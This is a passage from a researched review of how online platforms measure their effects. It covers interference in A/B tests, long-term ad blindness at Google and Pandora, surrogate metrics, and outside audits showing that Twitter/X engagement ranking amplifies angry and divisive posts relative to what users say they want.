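In *Measuring Service-Level Learning Effects in Search Via Query-Randomized Experiments* (2023), Musgrave, Han and Gupta measured the problem at Amazon, where the search engine ranks products partly by how often earlier customers clicked them after the same query. They tested a version that explored new products more. When they randomised customers, both groups' rankings used the same click records, so good products that the new version discovered also rose in the comparison group's results.

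To avoid this, the researchers ran a second test that randomised queries instead of customers. For example, everyone who searched for "tent" might get the exploring version and everyone who searched for "lamp" the ordinary one. What the system learned about tents then stayed mostly within the tent searches.

| Effect of more exploration | Customers randomised | Queries randomised |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases | −0.02% | +0.66% |
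| Purchases of new products | +0.48% | +2.21% |

Only the two results in the second column were statistically significant. For all purchases, the 95% confidence intervals of the two tests do not overlap (−0.21% to 0.17% against 0.28% to 1.03%). A company that ran only the usual kind of test would have rejected a real improvement. The same sharing also makes ordinary ranking improvements look smaller than they are, because the products that a better ranking promotes collect clicks, which then raise them in the old ranking too.

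When a test randomises queries, the same customer gets the exploring version for some searches and the ordinary version for others, so the test can't measure how exploration affects what people do in later searches. A small number of popular queries also account for much of the traffic, which makes the results noisier unless analysts correct for how each query performed before the test. The exploration study on the short-video platform split the videos as well as the users. This is another way to deal with the sharing between groups, but it leaves each group with fewer videos to choose from.

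The groups also share advertisers, which can make a change look better in a test than it is. Suppose an advertiser has a budget of $100 a day and normally spends $50 on each group. A new version shows the ad more often and uses $60 of the budget, leaving $40 for the comparison group. The test shows a 50% gain in revenue, but the advertiser still spends $100 a day when the company gives the new version to everybody.

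### Habits that outlast the test

Even when the groups are kept separate, a test's overall result can hide whether an effect lasted. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a four-week test in Microsoft's Edge browser, in which a message invited people to add a favourite site to the new tab page. Clicks on the page's list of sites rose by 2.07%. The increase came from the visit on which the message appeared, and the team found no significant effect on later visits. If the team had looked only at the four-week total, the message would have seemed a lasting success, and they might have built more like it.

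Effects can also grow, for example when a new recommender needs time to learn what each person likes. But apparent trends in the first few days are usually noise. Kohavi and colleagues show a graph in which the effect of a new feature seems to improve steadily, although both groups were using identical versions. They found no Bing experiment in which a significant effect later reversed and became significant in the opposite direction because users had got used to the change.

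That is reassuring about what happens during a test, which often lasts only a week or two, but it can't rule out slower changes. Bing had direct evidence that habits can outlast an experiment. After one 47-day test ended, the two groups differed in how often they came back for about three more weeks. In another case, a bug gave one group a very bad experience, and three months later those users had still not fully returned to their old level of use.

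Bing discovered this because it reused the same groups in later tests, which produced strange results until engineers learned to reshuffle the users. Those users had changed their habits after a noticeably bad experience. Milder annoyances may take much longer to have an effect. If a site shows more low-quality ads, people may need months to learn to ignore them, and until then, their extra clicks will look like a gain in a short test.

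## Long randomised experiments: effects that appear after months

### Learning to ignore ads

Google's search-ads team designed experiments to detect whether people slowly learn to ignore ads. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) uses the term "ads blindness" for this effect and "sightedness" for the opposite, when good ads make people more willing to click.

Suppose a results page shows two ads and each gets a click 3% of the time, so 1,000 searches bring 60 clicks. The company adds a third ad. The click rate per ad drops to 2.4%, but three ads at that rate bring 72 clicks, so a two-week test shows a 20% gain. Over the next few months, users become warier of ads and the rate falls to 1.8%. The page now gets 54 clicks per 1,000 searches, 10% fewer than it did with two ads.

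A longer test would show the decline but not its cause, because the immediate effect of a third ad also varies with the season and with other software updates. This variation can easily obscure the effect of learning. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang found it basically impossible to correct for this statistically, so they changed the design of the experiment.

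In the first design, both groups get the same pages for a period after the treatment ends. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what the groups saw earlier. A similar period before the treatment checks that the groups started out alike. This design can't measure the effect until the treatment is over, often after several months.

The second design produces an estimate every day. Google draws a fresh random sample each day from a large pool of people who normally see two ads, and shows them three for that day only. It compares them with a group that has seen three ads for months. In the example, the newcomers click 2.4% of the time and the experienced group 1.8%, so learning has cut the click rate by a quarter. If Christmas shopping raises both rates by half, to 3.6% and 2.7%, the experienced group's rate is still a quarter lower.

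The team followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click gradually rose or fell, depending on the quality of the ads they had been seeing, and then levelled off.

Google recognised users by their cookies, small files that identify a browser, so it could follow only people who kept their cookies for months. These people may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because they see no reason for such a bias to vary with the quality of the ads.

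A company can't wait three months for every decision, so the team used its long experiments to build a model that predicts how people's willingness to click will change. The model uses what a short test can measure, mainly the relevance of the ads and the quality of their landing pages. If it forecasts a 25% fall in the click rate, the third ad's 72 clicks become 54 and the company rejects that ad. The free-phone ad C would also do badly, because its spam page makes people less willing to click on other advertisers' ads.

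Each long experiment supplied only one data point, and several tested similar changes, so a complicated model could easily have fitted the data by chance. The team therefore chose simple models that people could interpret. These predicted the effects of many changes to the ads system, but changes to page design were much harder to model.

Google acted on the findings in 2011 by changing the auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they click an ad. Later it cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. This is strong evidence that showing more ads can raise revenue in a short test without raising it in the long run. But these experiments, like others on users, don't measure how advertisers respond.

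### Twenty-one months of radio ads

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used Google's second design. They varied the minimum gap between ads in the feed while holding ad quality constant. More ads made members less willing to click, but over three months this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Occasional visitors changed more slowly than daily users but eventually changed more. Most of the long-term effects were still developing after three months, so the final effects may be larger.

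*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Pandora, an internet radio service, ran on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Each of nine groups got a different combination of three, four or six interruptions an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per interruption. The schedules ranged from 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the lightest group actually heard 2.7 and the heaviest 5.0, because Pandora did not always have an ad to play and the experiment covered only its mobile apps.

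By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. Playing 10% more ads reduced listening by about 0.2% in the first month or so and by 0.7% by the end, so a one-month test would have found only about a third of the long-run effect. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to settle. Subscriptions settled in less than six months.

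About 42% of the decline in listening caused by the ads came from people using Pandora on fewer days, 40% from people who stopped listening altogether, and only 18% from people listening less on the days they used it. A test that measured only the length of a visit would therefore have missed most of the decline.

Even so, the long-run effect on listening is small. The group given the most ads got 84% more per hour than the group given the fewest and listened about 4.5% less, so it heard roughly 75% more ads in total. More of its members also paid for the ad-free version. Pandora allowed the researchers to publish on the understanding that they would not discuss what the company should do about the results.

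Pandora would have drawn wrong conclusions from its logs alone. Some cities and age groups attract more advertisers than others, so their listeners hear more ads regardless of the experiment. When Goli and colleagues used such differences to estimate the effects of more ads, their estimates were biased, and some had the wrong sign. For example, they estimated from the logs that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more ads increased them.

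### Nine years without ads

A holdout group is a set of users a company excludes from a change for a long time to measure its lasting effect. Facebook has had one for advertising since 2013. The company randomly assigns about 0.5% of people, when they open an account, to a version with almost no ads.

In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared how much the two groups valued Facebook, using a representative sample of 53,083 people. They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month. In the United States the offers ranged from $5 to $100, and every answer had a 2% chance of becoming a real deal, which gave people a reason to answer honestly (working-paper version, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024).

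The median person wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook without ads and $31.04 to give up Facebook with them. The difference is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more). But people with ads spent 9.4% less time on the site, so the version without ads would have looked clearly better if judged by time spent.

The survey went only to people who had used Facebook in the previous month. If ads had driven some users away for good, as they did at Pandora, those users would be missing from the group with ads, which would bias the comparison in favour of advertising. The study also compares normal advertising with almost none, so it doesn't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ad load. Four of the seven authors worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and a fifth did while the research was under way.

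A search-engine experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang suggests the opposite of what Google's did. Kinni (2024), in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads. (You Might Be Surprised.)*, reports that a widely used American search engine raised the score an ad needed to appear among the main results. The change applied to half of nearly three million users for two months in 2017, and it moved 17% of those ads to the side of the page. These users gradually came to use the search engine less than the other half did. The drop was largest among occasional users and people who also used other search engines.

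Sahni and Zhang concluded that users had preferred the version with more ads. They inferred this from behaviour rather than by asking users, which is risky in search because people may search more when the results are worse, as happened with the bug at Bing. Two details support their conclusion. The drop in searches was gradual, whereas it would have appeared on the first day if people had simply needed fewer attempts to find something. It was also largest among those who could most easily go elsewhere. The ads also linked to new websites that the ordinary results did not yet include, so moving them aside took away something useful.

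### Why the ad experiments differ

The experiments largely agree on time spent. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, calculate from Facebook's holdout group that 10% more ads reduce time on the site by about 0.9%, close to Pandora's 0.7%. They also ran an experiment with 1,810 American Facebook users who installed a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the ads raised active time by only 6%, and the effect on engagement did not grow over 19 weeks.

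People evidently tolerate a lot of advertising before they use a free service much less, but they can also keep using it and stop paying attention to the ads. A radio ad plays even if nobody is listening closely, whereas a search engine earns nothing from an ad that people have learned to skip. This may be why Google could remove half of its mobile ads without losing money, while Pandora's heaviest schedule still delivered far more ads than its lightest.

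The other difference is the quality of the ads. For a second set of users, the extension kept the number of ads the same but replaced each person's ads with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. In the long run, they spent 13% less time on the site, a bigger change than the 6% from hiding most of the ads. That fits Google's finding that the quality of past ads drives blindness and sightedness. It would also explain why LinkedIn, which held quality constant, saw little learning, and why Sahni and Zhang's users missed ads that had cleared a quality threshold.

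I would not lean too hard on the 13%, which comes from a small experiment on desktop computers.

Neither version of the extension detectably changed how much people said they would need to be paid to leave Facebook, but the study had so few participants that it could have detected only a large effect.

### The sleep reminders

In the short-video experiment described in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, the system may have adjusted to its users, rather than users slowly adjusting to the system as in the ad experiments.

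The platform, one of the largest in China, wanted people to spend less of the night on its app. It had 28 celebrities record videos of under 30 seconds, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For eight days in the spring of 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to these videos' scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a reminder appeared in a user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted video. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

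The study compared 100,000 users from the boosted group with 100,000 others. About 18% of the boosted group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the boosted group and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. Among those who saw one because of the boost, late-night use nearly doubled.

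The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. (Their week-by-week analysis gives slightly lower figures for the campaign itself.)

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Week 1 | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Week 4 | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| Week 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| Week 8 | +3.6% | not significant |

The late-night effect is statistically significant in every week. The effect on total use after the campaign is much less certain, and in several weeks it is not significant at the 5% level.

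According to the paper, the campaign worked as accidental exploration. Suppose the software gives a user 2% celebrity videos when 6% would suit them best. It shows so few that ordinary viewing raises its estimate of the ideal share only to 2.4%. The paper assumes that the platform ignores shifts this small because updating has a cost. When the campaign puts a celebrity in the feed and the user watches, the estimate rises to 4%, which is enough to trigger an update. The feed then keeps showing more celebrity videos after the campaign ends.

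The feeds did change in roughly this way. The largest increases were in the kinds of video that, before the experiment, tended to be recommended to the same people as celebrity videos. Games' share of recommendations rose by almost 4% and stayed there, while books' share fell by 2.4%. People also became more likely to play almost everything they were offered, with no clear link to celebrity content. If the celebrities had only advertised their own kind of entertainment, this increase should have appeared mainly in related videos. The paper takes the broader increase as a sign that the software had also got better at choosing videos within each category.

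Other evidence fits less well. Celebrity videos gained only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, much less than games. The paper predicts the biggest change among users who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, because the system had most to learn about them. The estimates do peak there, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. One short video is also very little evidence for a system that records hundreds of responses a day, and many recommenders refit daily without waiting for a large shift.

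A simpler possibility is habit. Someone enjoys a video at 2 a.m. and keeps watching, they stay up later that week, and some of the new routine lasts. The late-night effect shrank by about three-quarters over eight weeks, as a fading habit would. The paper argues that a habit would repeat people's old viewing and would not change how they divide it among 38 categories of video. But if people watch more games and fewer book reviews at night than during the day, more night viewing would change the mix by itself, and the paper does not test for this. More night viewing would also make people more likely to play whatever came next. Live-stream viewing did not rise, which is evidence against a general attachment to the app, though fewer streams may be available at that hour.

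Both processes may have contributed. To separate them, a platform could repeat the campaign and keep the responses of half the boosted users out of the training data. If those users' late-night viewing stayed just as high, the recommender's learning would not explain it.

Because both groups share a model, the comparison probably understates any learning by the system. The reminders may also have worked as the platform intended for some people. Late-night use fell by about 2% among users who had not been on the app at night in the week before, though this could easily be chance.

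If the paper is right about the mechanism, the training loop corrected a real error, because the software had underestimated how much people would watch of certain videos. But its score did not account for sleep, so when a user watched a video urging them to go to bed, the software treated that as a sign that they wanted to watch more. The researchers did not measure sleep or well-being either, so the extra viewing shows that the campaign failed in its aim, but not whether people were worse off.

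### Predicting the long-term result

A surrogate metric is a quantity that a company can measure soon and use to predict a later outcome. Google's model of ad blindness uses this week's ad quality as a surrogate to predict next season's clicks. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* describes a similar ideal, in which a company judges its short tests by metrics that predict long-term value well.

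In the simplest version, the company studies past data to find β, the amount by which the long-term outcome changes when the surrogate rises by one unit. It then runs a short test and calculates:

predicted long-term effect = β × effect on the surrogate

If past experiments show that each 1% rise in second-week visits goes with a 0.5% rise in subscriptions a year later, the company can estimate a new feature's effect on subscriptions after two weeks. A feature that raises second-week visits by 2% should raise subscriptions by 1%.

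This forecast is valid only if the feature affects subscriptions solely through visits. If the feature also annoys people and makes them cancel later, the forecast won't account for those cancellations. Similarly, showing the third search ad raises clicks immediately, but it also makes people more likely to ignore ads later. Google added ad quality to its prediction to account for this separate effect.

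β must also describe what happens when the company changes the surrogate, which may differ from the pattern across users. On Facebook, people who spend more time on the site ask for more money to give it up. Removing ads raised time spent by about 10%. If value had risen in proportion, people without ads would have asked for about $3.20 more than the others, which is just outside the confidence interval. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to whether removing ads made Facebook more valuable to users.

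Finally, β has to carry over to new kinds of change. Pandora's results suggest estimating the long-term effect by multiplying the first month's effect by three. On LinkedIn the learned effect was small compared with the immediate one, and on Facebook the effect of hiding ads did not grow at all, so this rule would have exaggerated the long-term harm of ads on both. Google's model had the same limitation for page design. A company that uses a surrogate to pick the best of hundreds of ideas also tends to pick ideas whose benefits it overestimates, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

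Companies use surrogates anyway, because the outcomes they care about are slow to appear and rare. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, worked on predicting whether people return to a platform. Return visits are hard to optimise directly because a single recommendation has little influence on them. *Experiments with Predictive Long Term Guardrail Metrics* (2022) recommends using forecasts of long-term metrics to decide whether to launch a change, especially in businesses such as memberships, where the immediate effect is not very informative.

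*DCEO* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Alibaba whose surrogate is meant to reflect what causes customers to buy more, rather than only what predicts it. A shop's search engine ranks single products, but the company cares about how much each customer buys over a longer period. The system combines existing predictions, such as the chances of a click or a purchase, into a new score for each product, with weights that depend on the customer and the search. One model estimates how much a customer will go on to buy, given the average score of the products they saw. A second model adjusts the weights so that a small rise in this average produces the largest estimated rise in buying.

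They average the scores over a fixed number of products because totals can mislead. Suppose a customer sees 100 products and dislikes five. A better ranking keeps the customer browsing, so they see 150 and dislike six. The total has gone up although the rate has fallen from 5% to 4%.

In a 41-day A/B test, the new score raised the value of sales by 0.36% compared with the company's usual proxy. This is good evidence that the method improves sales over about six weeks. The method's internal estimates are less well supported, because the first model is trained on ordinary records of what customers saw and bought, which can be confounded. For example, someone furnishing a new flat may both see higher-scoring products and spend more.

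## Surveys and outside audits: what users say and what they click

Most of the experiments described so far recorded what people did, such as how often they clicked or how long they listened. Finding out whether people want what a feed shows them requires asking them. Researchers call the answers stated preferences, and call the preferences that platforms infer from behaviour revealed preferences. Much of the public evidence on how far the two differ comes from outside researchers, who recruit volunteers to install a browser extension that copies or rearranges their feeds.

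### An audit of Twitter's ranking

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the screen so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the 10 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each person then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, saying how angry the author was, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

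Earlier research had found that angry posts get more engagement, but that could be because people choose to follow angry accounts. The chronological feed reflects those choices without any ranking, so extra anger in the ranked feed must come from the algorithm.

| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
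| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The differences are given in standard deviations so that different scales can be compared. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 moves a tweet from the middle to about the 68th percentile. Tweets in the ranked feed were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24) and left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

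Readers felt slightly happier with the ranked feed, by 0.12, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms keep the versions that bring users back.

People liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, but liked the political ones less. The overall gain must therefore come from the non-political tweets, either because people preferred the ones the algorithm picked or because it showed more of them. But Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a testing process that judged feeds by time spent would keep the ranking.

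The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader didn't want to see more like it, and kept the top 10 of the roughly 20 they had collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the ranked one. But it became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly by dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore strengthen echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold.

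Ranking by stated preferences may not always shift feeds towards the reader's own side. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which it showed people less content from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. People may favour their own political side deliberately but their own race more by reflex. In Milli and colleagues' own study, the pool also had only 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it may have contained few civil tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a lot without the shift towards the reader's own side.

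The third feed also had the advantage of using people's actual answers about the tweets it ranked. Platforms can't match this because they have to guess most of those answers.

The audit looked at feeds at only one point in time, and its volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It may understate the algorithm's effect over time, because the chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's influence. People follow accounts that the algorithm introduces to them, as Gauthier and colleagues later found on X, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed.

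### Angry replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked about broad values instead of single posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and measured how important each person found 19 values, including caring, tradition and achievement. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts these people followed, so the researchers could see which values made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed.

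The researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with two others, one based on posts from accounts the person followed and one based on what the algorithm amplified. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings match, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.30 for followed accounts, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. It was −0.15 for what the algorithm amplified. On average, the algorithm amplified posts about following rules, security and tradition more than posts about caring and dependability.

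| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second study, amplification was −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The mismatch therefore looks real but modest for Democrats, and there may be none for Republicans.

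Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but also reply to things that annoy them. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded actions, but X's formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, the 68 replies in every 1,000 actions would count as much as 1,836 likes, about twice as much as the other 932 actions would count if all of them were likes. At the newer weight of 10 likes per reply, the same 68 replies would count as much as 680 likes.

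The study has little data on replies. The researchers had value labels for 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. The study is also observational. Popular posts on X express values closer to those of Republicans, which could explain part of the party difference. Epstein and colleagues say the reply mechanism still needs a causal test.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* presents the result more strongly, as evidence that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. However, the correlations for likes and reposts are in the opposite direction.

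The best support for the mechanism comes from X itself. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait and that the company knew it. The month before, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts from friends, and by Bier's account this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. A reply to a friend is more likely to be conversation than a quarrel, so the change weights the two kinds of reply differently.

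### Letting people choose the values

If people can say what they value, a platform could rank posts by that directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for X using the same 19 values. A language model identifies which values a post expresses, the user sets a weight for each value, and the software combines the two into a score. Someone who raises the weight on caring and lowers the weight on dominance should see more posts about helping neighbours and fewer about crushing rivals.

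In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw their own posts in two orders, one based on values they had chosen and the other used by X. They could tell which was which, though this became harder when they had adjusted several values at once.

The engagement ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking people asked for. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall's tau was 0.06. This statistic is the share of post pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a value of 0.06 means they agreed on about 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. The experiments tested whether people could recognise their chosen values, which is a weaker test than whether they would be happier with the new feed after a month.

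For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted reliable news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants mostly blamed the algorithm, which they said put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers then asked them to build a news feed for an imaginary person, to reduce the temptation to claim refined tastes in order to look good.

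The participants judged the feeds they had made more satisfying than one that maximised engagement, and the sources in them were more reliable. They balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance, and considered the imaginary person's social life. People may be stricter when choosing for others than for themselves, and they may judge feeds they have just made generously. The researchers also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said and what they did, so the interviews help to explain the gap but can't show how common it is.

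### Does changing the feed change people?

An audit can show that a feed contains more angry content than its users want, but not that the feed makes them angrier. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from an institute at George Washington University, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, though Facebook users saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no significant effect on hostility between the parties over the next three months. Experiments from the same period that removed reshared posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarisation.

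Switching to chronological order changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out. For example, more politics might raise hostility while less incivility lowers it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts on X for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. After three days with no changes, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

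People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In answers to questions placed inside the feed, anger fell by 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by 5 in the second. The effect on emotions did not show up in a survey after the experiment, so it was probably brief. Neither change to the feed had a measurable effect on likes, reshares or time spent.

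The estimate of 2.1 degrees is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and flagged posts made up more than a tenth of what these people normally saw. The effect would presumably be smaller for X users who see few such posts.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. Two of the five new rankings moved constructive posts up, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. The other three added posts that defied stereotypes about the parties, posts likely to interest both parties, or reliable news. Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards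 their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades.

Stray and colleagues' 1.5 degrees and Piccardi's 2.1 measure different things, although Stray's team compares them as a sign that such results replicate. Piccardi's figure is warmth towards the other party, while part of the 1.5 comes from people cooling towards their own. The experiments also produced different results for answers given inside the feed. Piccardi and colleagues found their larger effects there, but Stray and colleagues' *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports none.

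The test on Bluesky, a smaller social network that lets outsiders build feeds, had a different result. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that William Brady's team randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one held back the small number of extreme accounts that post a great deal. The engagement feed contained much more moral outrage than the chronological one. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently.

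People on the engagement feed underestimated how tolerant others were of toxic posts, though the team had expected them to overestimate it. In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady suggests that this is because toxic posts often come with a crowd of people objecting to them.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Hostility between parties | Use of the platform |
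|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | Up to 3 months | No significant effect | Fell substantially |
| Gauthier and colleagues, X | Algorithm turned on or off | 7 weeks | No significant effect | Rose when turned on |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Fewer or more hostile posts | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 colder towards the other party | No significant effect |
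| Stray and colleagues, three platforms | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller | Fell on Facebook and Reddit, rose on X |

The two experiments that turned whole algorithms on or off did not change hostility, while the two that targeted particular kinds of post changed it slightly. Content may matter more than the ranking method, but differences in platform, year and recruitment could also explain the pattern. Effects on what people see are much better established than effects on what they think, as the review *Consensus or conflict?* also concludes.

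Stray and colleagues argue that even a tiny effect matters because a platform could apply the ranking change to everybody indefinitely. They expect the effect to grow if less hostile users share less hostile posts and if creators adapt to the new ranking. Both mechanisms are plausible, but an experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand scattered people cannot test either.

### Survey answers as a ranking signal

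Platforms use survey answers, usually by predicting them and adding the predictions to the ranking score. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that this can improve user retention, so it need not cost the company money.

The company trains this prediction model on the few posts that people rated, using information it has about every post and user, such as the post's topic and the user's past behaviour. Predicted answers therefore shape the feeds of even those users who have never filled in a survey.

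The prediction is a new proxy, and it can be wrong even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 1,000 people see a post and half are glad they did. If 2% of the glad people and 1% of the others answer the survey, the platform gets 10 favourable answers and 5 unfavourable ones. A model trained on these answers will estimate that two-thirds of people like the post. Sending more surveys will not fix this, because the glad people will still be more likely to answer.

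The model also gives the same prediction for users who behave alike but feel differently, like the two possible guests in Kleinberg and colleagues' potato chip story, unless the log contains some other difference between them.

Having few survey answers also slows correction. Suppose 2% of people who see a new kind of post click on it, and one in 10,000 answers a question about it. The system gets 100 clicks after 5,000 showings but needs a million showings, 200 times as many, to get 100 answers. Until then, it forecasts satisfaction from older posts that seemed similar, while its forecast of clicks is already up to date. If the new posts are clickbait, the system therefore gets evidence that people click on them long before it gets enough answers to correct for their dissatisfaction.

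If a company repeatedly tests versions and chooses between them by predicted satisfaction, it will tend to favour those whose satisfaction the model overestimates, a problem common to any proxy. The company can check for this by surveying a fresh random sample of users about what each version showed them. These surveys again yield few answers, but they measure users' responses directly instead of predicting them.

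Even accurate answers about single posts can miss how people feel about a whole session, since someone might honestly say yes to each of 50 short videos and still regret the evening. Kim and colleagues point out that such ratings are also tiring to give and hard to generalise to other posts, which is one reason to ask people about values instead.

### When the measures disagree

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may fail to predict behaviour and may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. Some actions also reflect people's values better than others. On X, reposts matched users' stated values fairly well and replies hardly did, so a platform could learn more about values from clicks than it does now by giving deliberate actions more weight than reactive ones.

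Users' survey answers also depend on the question. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment comparing recommendations for what people actually wanted with recommendations for what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But they felt that the second kind was a better use of their time, and they were more willing to pay for that service and to use it again. A platform choosing between the two systems by survey would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on whether it asked "Did you enjoy this?" or "Was this time well spent?"

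In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new rankings slightly reduced hostility between the parties and raised time on X by about 20 seconds a day, yet people reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Adding reliable news reduced hostility the most but also worsened those reports the most. On Bluesky, by contrast, people with the less extreme feed said after the election that they enjoyed the platform more than people with the engagement feed did. If users dislike a feed that makes them less hostile to their neighbours, neither their clicks nor their survey answers will count in its favour, and someone has to decide how much weight to give the effect on their neighbours.

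Asking about broad values also has problems. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built only from people's stated values could become "value echo chambers", though he guessed that many people also care about seeing a diverse set of views. Someone who values tolerance may want to read intolerant posts to argue with them. If that person replies every morning to a politician they despise, the log of replies wouldn't show whether they consider the habit a civic duty or wish they could give it up.

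## Case histories: changing the measure inside companies and under outside pressure

Automatic feedback loops do not detect when a company is measuring the wrong thing, and companies rarely run controlled experiments to find out. Most of the evidence therefore comes from accounts of what particular companies did, given by their staff, journalists or people suing them.

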